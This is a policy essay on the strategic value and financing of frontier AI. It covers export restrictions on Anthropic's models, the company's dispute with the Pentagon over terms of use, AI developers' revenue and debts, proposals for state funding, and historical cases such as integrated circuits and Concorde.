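Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the extent to which companies and individual military services, left to themselves, would manage the asset badly for the country because some of the gains or losses fall on others. Nationalization here means the extent to which those gains and losses fall on one nation and not its rivals, rather than state ownership.

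Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry units depend on machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so the state has no externality to correct. A new brewing technique might be hard for competitors to copy, but it would barely affect national power. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is important and far too expensive for one firm, but 35 nations share the project and its results. Aircraft engines score highly on all three.

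Ding and Dafoe identify three sources of such externalities. Early leaders in cumulative assets, such as aircraft engines, build up experience and scale that make it hard for others to enter. Firms invest too little in these assets because the costs are high and the returns slow. Infrastructure assets, such as railways in the nineteenth century, benefit so many other industries that their builders can't collect most of the gains. Dependency assets have few suppliers and few substitutes. Before the First World War, for example, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. A British blockade cut off Germany's supply during the war.

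The formula does not include commercial return. If a model is important to a nation's power and companies can't earn enough from it to provide it, the state has a reason to pay attention. But low profit alone does not show that a model is strategically important, because many unprofitable products are not very useful.

They also don't count an asset as strategic just because it changes what states can do to each other. They note that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states already take full account of the weapons' effects. A low score can therefore reflect good management of an asset, even one as powerful as nuclear weapons.

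The test is useful mainly because officials tend to consider only how important a technology is. Around 1990, several American bodies produced lists of critical technologies, and one panel set up to identify them gave no criteria, leaving the decision to 13 people. The Pentagon knew software was essential, but its weapons systems used some 400 programming languages and variants, and the office promoting a common language never had a budget above $7 million. Each service looked after its own projects and resisted a standard that would have helped all of them.

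Ding and Dafoe do not present this history as proof that using their test makes a country stronger. American machine tool makers lost ground to Japan, for instance, but Japan's later economic troubles removed the long-term danger. The scores also depend on judgement, so an official who wants a programme funded can rate it highly on all three factors.

### Chips, models and applications under the test

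In 2020, before large language models were widely used, Ding and Dafoe applied the test to AI as a whole. They thought AI was strategic mainly because it benefits many industries, and that policymakers paid too much attention to the risk of losing supplies. Scoring chips, frontier models and applications separately gives quite different results.

Advanced chips are the clearest example of how strategic goals differ from commercial return. Nearly all of them come from TSMC in Taiwan. A cloud company will consider its own losses if that supply stops, but not those of every hospital, bank and military unit that relies on its data centres. A chip can also be in only one country at a time, so the gains are national. An asset can still be both strategic and profitable. According to CNAS, Nvidia had revenue of $130 billion in its 2025 financial year, 56% of which was net profit.

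A frontier model's strategic level falls over time. Suppose a new model rates 0.9 for importance, 0.8 for externality and 0.9 for nationalization, using invented scores out of 1. Multiplying these gives a strategic level of about 0.65. Once a rival can download an equally good model, nationalization might fall to 0.2 and the strategic level to 0.14, even though the original model is as capable as before. In late 2026, it took roughly two to seven months for such a model to become available.

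The ability to keep producing frontier models lasts longer than the lead of any one model. Ding and Dafoe cite research on stealth aircraft showing that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the collective experience of large organisations, so a rival cannot get it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. Likewise, a thief who copies a finished model's parameters does not get the experience or the chips needed to train the next one.

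Most AI applications have little strategic value individually. For example, a company that sells an AI booking system captures much of the system's value, and a rival country can easily build its own. But thousands of such applications together could do for an economy what railways did, and no single seller would capture all of the benefit. An application can also create a dependency, as the Pentagon found after it built Claude into its Maven data platform. If the supplier refuses to continue or goes bankrupt, the military has a problem regardless of how much the application earned.

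### What different customers reward

Developers design products for paying customers, so national security depends partly on who those customers are. CNAS considers four markets: businesses, consumers, governments, and internal use, where a developer keeps a model for its own work. It assesses how much each market would reward companies for preventing misuse and keeping AI under control, two of the three American interests it identifies. The third, a geopolitical lead, depends more on where chips and models are sold.

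Businesses tend to be cautious. A power company whose AI system caused a blackout could face lawsuits and regulators, so it has good reason to pay for a reliable one. People in the industry expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue, which CNAS considers a good sign. But the same caution slows adoption. In US Census Bureau surveys, only 18% of businesses said they used AI for any purpose. Even a careful buyer struggles to find the safer product, because developers publish safety information in different formats and write it mainly for specialists.

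Consumers have less reason to pay for security. Someone using a chatbot may worry about losing personal data, but probably won't switch because of how the chatbot affects the security of the electricity grid. Developers in this market often earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they benefit most from keeping people engaged.

Governments have more reason than other customers to care about catastrophes, since they have to deal with the consequences. They can also write safety requirements into contracts, which other buyers may adopt. But a government has police and military powers that no business has, and it may press a developer to remove safeguards that limit how it uses those powers.

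A developer that keeps a model for internal use has no outside customers to make demands about it. CNAS gives the example of a biotechnology company that automates its research in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. Keeping the model private reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the company's precautions. CNAS therefore recommends requiring developers to tell the government about the most severe risks of the models they use internally.

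Business customers have more reason to pay for reliability than for safeguards against misuse. A bank wants a model that makes no mistakes with its accounts, but it gains almost nothing if the model refuses to help a criminal attack a hospital. Suppose a safeguard would add $50 a year to each customer's bill and prevent $10 of harm to that customer and $200 of harm to strangers. It would be worth having, but no customer acting alone would pay for it. CNAS proposes clearer legal liability and a market for AI insurance, so that developers and users would pay for more of the harm to others.

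### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to tools for finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

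The models came back in an order that reflected security priorities. On June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Anthropic said they were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A company concerned only with revenue would have wanted Fable 5, the widely sold model, back first.

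Going 19 days without the two models could have cost Anthropic roughly $700 million in revenue. This estimate uses the company's revenue in the following quarter, which was $16.95 billion, or about $184 million a day. It assumes that the two models would have brought in a fifth of that and that none of their users switched to an older Claude model. The one-fifth share is a guess, and many users probably did switch, so the real loss may have been much smaller. Anthropic and its customers bore the loss, rather than the government.

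Officials were not formally required to weigh that cost against the danger. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. A review could have given trade officials a chance to object.

The decision also surprised the industry. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that using software remotely did not count as an export. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. One customer with employees in Canada sued. Foreign buyers had seen that they could lose access to an American model overnight, which gave them a reason to keep a Chinese or open-weight model as a backup.

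Anthropic's revenue in the next quarter shows little sign of lasting commercial damage. The security benefit is harder to judge. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would misuse the models. A 19-day delay does little to stop a patient spy agency, so most of the benefit would have had to come from fixing the safeguards or vulnerable software in that time. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A staged release like this costs the developer less than a sudden withdrawal because no customer relies on the model yet.

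### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over terms of use, and price had little to do with it. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

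At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened its developer, Anthropic, with two measures that are hard to reconcile. He could declare the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or treat it as essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic still refused to lift the restrictions, and within days the administration declared it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon nevertheless required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

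A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms would normally buy from someone else. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer said the Pentagon could have done so, and the government's lawyer replied that the government could not trust the company and feared "new red lines". Thayer (2026) sides with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military can't plan operations with confidence if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

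That concern is reasonable in principle, since no army wants to negotiate with a contractor in the middle of a battle, but it describes less well what Anthropic could do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, alter a model after delivery or shut it down. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic's main power was that it could decline to supply the next model, and a military that wants to stay at the frontier needs a new one every few months.

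By refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic risked far more than the $200 million. It feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because defence contractors would have had to stop dealing with it and other customers were becoming nervous. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. A company that cared only about its 2026 revenue would probably have accepted the terms, although some customers and employees may value a reputation for keeping to its limits.

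Judges disagreed about how to weigh these interests. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during an active conflict. In August the California court ruled that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In September the Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

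The outcome also matters to other suppliers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could make them a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, is not neutral, because it filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But if good companies avoid defence work because a disagreement over terms could endanger the rest of their business, the military will have fewer models to choose from.

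### American and Chinese priorities

American and Chinese policy documents rank frontier capability, diffusion and self-reliance differently. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, presents AI as a race that the United States must win. It gives priority to faster innovation and more data centres at home. It also tries to reconcile sales with restriction by treating allies and adversaries differently. It calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allies, and for enforcing chip controls more strictly against adversaries. The June withdrawal departed from this approach by cutting off allies as well.

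China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 focus on use, calling for adoption of AI-powered devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Self-reliance has been a priority for longer. The industrial plan *Made in China 2025* favoured ten industries with similar aims, and American officials mentioned it 116 times in a 2018 report on Chinese trade practices, as Ding and Dafoe note. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China had to master advanced chips and basic software.

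Broadly, the American plan puts frontier capability first and the spread of American products abroad second, and treats self-reliance mostly as making more chips at home. The Chinese documents set the most specific targets for diffusion and treat self-reliance as a condition for everything else. Some of this difference probably comes from circumstances, since a country that can't buy enough advanced chips has good reason to emphasise what it can do with cheaper models. Neither government discloses all its spending on the frontier.

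China also faces the conflict between security and competitiveness. When Moonshot AI or Z.ai publishes a model's parameters, users around the world adopt Chinese technology for free, which increases China's influence and helps its cloud companies. But the American military can download the same model, so China gives up any relative advantage it had. CNAS wants the United States to support American open-weight models so that it doesn't leave this market to Chinese developers, but the United States would then give up any relative advantage it had in the same way.

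### Commercial success as a security policy

Many of these conflicts would matter less if commercial success were itself the best security policy. On this view, a government should help its AI companies sell as much as possible, because their revenue pays for the next frontier model. Anthropic's revenue gives this view considerable support. The company's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $25 million a quarter, and contracts of that size could never have paid for a frontier model. Its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly 700 times as much.

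CNAS contrasts AI with nuclear energy, where the US government built the bomb first and allowed private power stations about a decade later. With AI, companies reached the frontier first and governments became their customers. Restrictions can also hurt a leader, because a company that sells less has less to spend on staying ahead.

The policy fails when customers and the state want different things. Customers may prefer a cheaper model when the state needs a stronger one, and they pay very little to prevent harm to other people. A company that depends on customers' money also has no commercial reason to halt promising research because the government fears the result. Officials reportedly had such a fear when they asked developers to pause research on breaking encryption.

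Depending on other people's money also weakens the government's bargaining position. Threatening to cancel a government agreement achieves little when it accounts for about 0.15% of a company's revenue. The administration's stronger threat was to the rest of Anthropic's business, but carrying it out would have reduced the revenue that was supposed to keep the country ahead.

The argument that chip sales help the home country by funding research is weakest when the buyer is a rival. If a chip company sells $10 billion of chips to a rival country and spends a tenth of the revenue on research, the home country gains $1 billion of research. Much of that research will take years to produce a better chip, while the rival can use its $10 billion of chips as soon as they arrive. When factories are already selling every chip they can make, the sale may not raise the company's revenue, because a buyer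 at home would have taken the same chips.

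## Who pays when commercial returns fall short

Leaving frontier AI to the market works only while someone in the market will pay for it. In the third quarter of 2026, customers covered about 97% of Anthropic's operating expenses and about 43% of OpenAI's. Investors and lenders made up most of the difference, and governments contributed very little.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and lose

Anthropic's figures below come from its stock market filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaked investor documents and unnamed sources. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives its revenue and margin, and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives its full operating loss.

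| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The adjusted margins leave out some expenses, mainly stock-based compensation. The revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

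Anthropic's operating loss was small and partly due to timing. The company had rented extra computing at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it would owe, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The business itself generated $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months.

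So one leading developer's models come close to paying for themselves, including the research on their successors, and the other's do not. OpenAI's position has worsened since September. Its annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below its internal target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last just under three years at that rate. It is also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

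Anthropic's risk comes more from its signed spending commitments, which total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months. Four quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion, which is less than the amount due and would also have to cover payroll.

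The share sale of November 2026 covers that gap for now. Investors paid $81 billion for 980 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic sold about 956 million of them, raising roughly $79 billion before fees, enough to meet the first year's commitments. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By December 4 they were 45% above the offer price. If later models disappoint, these shareholders will lose money, and Anthropic won't have to repay them.

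### When lenders share the risk

Lenders expect their money back, which is why the Bank of England is worried about AI. Its November report on financial stability estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

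Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, adds that these companies' total exposure has passed $4 trillion, including debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment. The companies could have to pay this amount, but the Bank does not predict that they will lose it.

The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in an AI developer that then spends the money on the same company's chips. Both can report growth even if no new customer pays for AI. If the developer fails, the chip company loses both an investment and a buyer, and funds that lent to either company may lose money too. Pension savers could then bear losses on a frontier model they never chose to finance, and their government would come under pressure to help.

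### What governments pay

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The contracts total at most $800 million, an amount of cash that OpenAI alone uses up in less than a week.

These small contracts paid for useful prototypes of AI tools for combat, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making. Biddle (2026), who obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit, reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the prototypes became the basis for tools now running on the military's classified networks.

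Even the wider US defence and intelligence budgets for AI are small beside private spending. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026, most of it for drones and other unmanned vehicles. The NSA reportedly spends billions a year on testing models. In the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) puts the largest American cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at over $300 billion in 2025 and cites projections of $700 billion for 2026. Bego concludes that the military market is too small to offset spending on that scale.

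In the United States, private investors subsidise the state's access to frontier models more than the state subsidises the companies. China's government pays a larger share of the cost. Bego cites a mid-2025 estimate, partly a forecast, that the government would supply about $56 billion of the $98 billion invested in Chinese AI that year.

### Forecasts that training would become unaffordable

Some researchers had expected private money to run out by now. In 2018 OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every 3.5 months. In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018), the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey calculated that continuing this trend would raise the cost of the largest run tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even with chips getting cheaper. He concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, and that the longer period would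 require spending on the scale of a national project.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar argument in *AI and Compute* (2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They called the growth in computation unsustainable because of its cost, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of running so many together. They thought progress would have to depend more on better methods and less on additional computation.

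The prediction that the trend had to stop was right. If costs had kept growing at even the slower of Carey's two rates, a $10 million run in 2018 would have been followed by one costing more than $5 trillion by mid-2026. The most expensive known run actually cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that record had taken more than three years to rise tenfold.

These forecasts can obscure how much private money would become available. The Apollo programme, a standard example of a project that only a state could afford, cost roughly $300 billion in today's money. Anthropic has committed nearly three times as much to computing and infrastructure, although it will pay over many years and has not yet earned most of the money. Training costs never grew large enough to force developers to turn to governments, and a loss of investors' confidence now seems a more likely reason.

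### Six ways for a state to pay

If that happened, a government would have to choose a form of support, and the choice would determine who loses money when a model disappoints. Suppose a company with no other assets spends $2 billion developing a model that will earn, after running costs, $5 billion if it succeeds or $500 million if it disappoints. The table shows how a state contribution of about $1 billion would divide the results, ignoring interest.

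| Form of support | State's loss if the model disappoints | Investors' loss if the model disappoints | Investors' profit if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the finished model's services | none | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Advance commitment to buy | none | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Loan guarantee | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Subsidy | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $4 billion |
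| Free use of public computing | $1 billion of computing time | $0.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Half ownership | $0.75 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion |

With an ordinary purchase, the state pays for work a finished model does and stops paying if the work is poor. The developer still has to raise the $2 billion before the model is finished, so a purchase helps little when investors have already lost confidence.

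An advance commitment is a promise to buy a set amount if a model passes an agreed test. A developer can show the promise to investors, and the state owes nothing if the model fails. The test is hard to write, because a developer may train its model to pass it without making the model useful. Developers also have to trust the promise. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic will have made some of them wonder whether they could lose the sale if the terms change.

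Under a loan guarantee, the state repays the lender if the company can't. In the example, the company borrows $1 billion and its shareholders put in the rest. The lender collects the $500 million that the model earns, and taxpayers owe the other $500 million. If the model succeeds, taxpayers get only a fee and whatever use the state makes of the model. The US Department of Energy experienced both outcomes after 2009. It lost most of the $535 million loan it had guaranteed for the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011. It also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan early, and Tesla's shareholders kept nearly all of the later gains.

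A subsidy costs the state the same whether the model succeeds or fails. Public computing is slightly safer, because if a model fails, the state still owns the machines and can give another team time on them. Britain took this approach with Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer for researchers. But chips lose value quickly, so a state that finds no good use for them within a few years loses most of what it paid.

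Ownership is the only one of these options that gives taxpayers a direct share of a success. In August 2025 the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. But buying shares does not always bring control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company run by its founders holds 50.1% of most shareholder votes and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Even if a government bought every share sold in November, it could still be unable to decide which model Anthropic trains next.

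### Francis's case for state-financed training

The most direct recent proposal for public money comes from Daniel Francis, who runs Abel Police, a company that sells AI to law enforcement. In an August article for Palladium magazine, Francis (2026) argues that Chinese open-weight models could destroy the business that pays for American ones.

He writes that research and training can account for more than half of a leading developer's computing bill, a cost that a firm running someone else's open-weight model avoids. If they make up half the bill, such a firm can charge half as much and still cover its computing. Many Chinese models may also be cheap because their makers trained them on American models' answers, in which case American companies' spending helps develop their own competitors.

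Francis thinks this is a security problem because AI may soon improve itself faster than human researchers could improve it. The first country to reach that point might gain a permanent lead. On that view, a state should pursue the technology "at nearly any cost", and it makes little sense to leave the funding to customers who use AI for everyday tasks such as programming and finding recipes.

He therefore proposes that the government guarantee or directly finance training runs. The public would get weakened models, and the government and its partners would keep the full versions. Eventually the state would finance all further training itself and use the resulting models. He prefers this to unofficially discouraging companies from using Chinese models, which Dean Ball of OpenAI had suggested the administration might be tempted to do.

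To support his claim that AI is already a core military tool, Francis writes that US Cyber Command's AI budget grew by 2,660% in one year, but he gives no dollar amounts. Cyber Command's request for fiscal 2026 included $5 million for a new AI project. If Francis started from that sum, a 27.6-fold increase would bring the budget to about $138 million, which Anthropic spends on computing in about 30 hours. The percentage reflects a tiny starting point and is little evidence of whether the government is ready to finance a frontier developer.

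His proposal also omits much of the cost of developing a model. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If a government financed only those runs, developers would still have to pay for the experiments that make a good run possible. To cover those as well, the government would have to fund whole research programmes, which cost billions of dollars a year at each company.

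Events since August have not gone the way Francis feared. Anthropic faced some pressure on prices, and cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before. But that was under 4% of the total, and its sales still grew by nearly half. OpenAI's stagnation fits his argument better, though reports attribute it largely to a poorly received model. The rivals gaining customers also include Anthropic and Google, which sell closed models too. Francis acknowledged that his plan might be unnecessary if customers kept paying for American models.

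The danger could still grow, since open-weight models were only about two to seven months behind in late 2026. But his remedy would create part of the shortfall it is meant to cover, because a developer that sells only weakened models will earn less, and the state will have to pay more whatever Chinese companies do.

The case for public funding is strongest when the government limits a model's sales. It already restricts some of the most capable models for security reasons, and the companies bear the lost revenue. If officials keep a model off the market for everyone's benefit, taxpayers can reasonably share the cost. That would justify compensation for a particular restriction, a much smaller commitment than paying for every future training run.

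### What a market correction might do

Bego draws a different conclusion from the same event, a collapse in the profitability of frontier models. She describes three races: to build the best model, to spread AI through an economy, and to find uses for it. Most of the money has gone into the first. If investors stopped believing in it, attention could move to the other two, where cheap open models are good enough and American spending matters less.

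The argument for expecting a correction is that AI spending exceeds revenue. Bego cites a 2025 Deutsche Bank analysis suggesting that the major AI companies would need to make up a shortfall of around $800 billion by 2028 to recover their investments. Her paper came out in April 2026, before Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in one quarter and then rose by nearly half in the next, so the shortfall may have changed considerably.

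After a correction, countries that had spent less could buy unused data centres cheaply and hire engineers laid off by failing companies. They would also have learned from others' mistakes. China, India and some European countries already emphasise cheaper models and wide use, so they would need to change less. Bego notes that this advantage is limited because AI chips become outdated much faster than the fibre-optic cables left over from the dot-com crash, which stayed useful for decades.

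She doesn't claim this outcome is certain. The largest companies might survive, buy their failed competitors and become even more dominant. Or governments might treat AI developers as too important to fail and keep the spending going, which is close to what Francis wants.

The main disagreement between Bego and Francis is about self-improving AI. A few years of low investment could be disastrous if the first country to build it gains a permanent lead. But if leads continue to last only months, a country can let investors take the loss and adopt the results later. Bego leaves human-level AI outside the scope of her paper, so she doesn't answer Francis on this point. Francis asserts that such systems are close but offers little evidence that the lead would be permanent.

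A crash would also leave behind finished models whose training had already been paid for, so a government could buy a bankrupt developer's best model for much less than it cost to create. The government would need to act before a foreign buyer did and persuade the research team to stay and build the successor.

### Waste, rescue and lost alternatives

Public money achieves nothing if the company would have trained the model anyway. Suppose a $1 billion subsidy raises the chance that a developer trains its next model from 90% to 95%. The state would then pay $20 billion, on average, for each additional model. The subsidy might not change the chance at all for a company that had just raised $79 billion from investors. It is more likely to matter to OpenAI, which had difficulty raising $20 billion, but that difficulty may also mean that investors have found a better developer to back.

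Companies also take worse risks when they expect a rescue. For example, a project that costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of earning $5 billion loses $500 million on average, so a sensible company would refuse it. If the state promises to cover $800 million of the loss after a failure, the company goes ahead because it now gains $220 million on average, while taxpayers lose an average of $720 million.

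Bego points out that AI companies have a strong incentive to present their products as tools of national power, especially if commercial growth slows. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that a government guarantee could make AI infrastructure cheaper to finance. She quickly withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company did not want a guarantee. Lenders may still expect government help, even without a written promise, if enough of the economy depends on AI spending, and they will then charge less for the risk than they should.

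Money spent on a training run can't be spent on other defences, such as repairing software. A billion dollars would pay 2,000 software maintainers $100,000 a year for five years. Publicly financed training would also take scarce chips from other users, some of whom may be running models for the same government.

### Early buyers of integrated circuits

Public money has helped some expensive technologies become cheap, including the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In 1962 it cost far more than the separate transistors that could do the same job in an office computer. The designers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo guidance computer were willing to pay because missiles and spacecraft had little room or weight to spare.

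John Tilton gives prices and sales for the whole American industry in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971).

| Year | Average price | Total sales | Government share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $31.60 | $16 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | $79 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $3.32 | $228 million | 43% |
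| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37% |

The government's share fell because civilian buyers entered the market. Its own spending kept rising, from $4 million in 1962 to about $115 million in 1968, and totaled roughly $400 million over the seven years. The price fell by about 40% a year as annual output grew from 80,000 circuits to some 134 million. With each doubling of output, the price dropped by about a quarter.

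Integrated circuit prices would probably have fallen without the military, though more slowly. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit largely with their companies' own money. The government mainly helped by buying large numbers of circuits when almost nobody else would, which gave manufacturers a reason to build production lines and learn to make fewer defective circuits.

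### Concorde

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, and expected to spend £150–170 million developing it. Development eventually cost more than £1 billion. Airlines took options on over 70 aircraft, but most dropped them after the large American airlines Pan Am and TWA withdrew in 1973. Only 14 aircraft entered service, all with the two countries' state-owned airlines. British Airways later made an operating profit on its Concorde flights, but ticket sales never repaid the public money spent on development.

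Neither Britain nor France could easily abandon Concorde. A new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, but the treaty had no withdrawal clause, and ministers feared that France would take them to court. By contrast, an American missile programme could order fewer circuits the next time or buy them from another manufacturer.

The two governments also had no pressing use of their own for the aircraft. They were betting that airlines would want it, but airlines had a cheaper alternative in ordinary jets, which were getting larger and more economical. Higher fuel prices and restrictions on supersonic flight over land made Concorde even less competitive. Making more Concordes would not have reduced the fuel each one burned, so Concorde had no rapid fall in price like the circuit's.

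A frontier model resembles the circuit in two of these respects. Governments have their own uses for it, and the cost of a given ability falls even faster than circuit prices did. But this fast decline weakens the case for public support, because civilian buyers may arrive within a year or two even without that support. A state that wants to stay at the frontier also has to replace its model about twice a year, whereas a missile could use the same circuit for decades.

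How the state pays may matter more than the technology. Paying several competing developers for completed security tasks would resemble the circuit purchases, because officials could stop if the results were poor. Financing one company's training runs to preserve a national lead, with no agreed point for stopping, would be much closer to Concorde. The American military tried both approaches in electronics. Before and while it bought circuits, the Army paid RCA to develop stackable "micro-modules" and the Air Force funded a Westinghouse project called molecular electronics. Neither became the industry standard. The circuits that did came from companies that had chosen their own designs and then sold them to the government.
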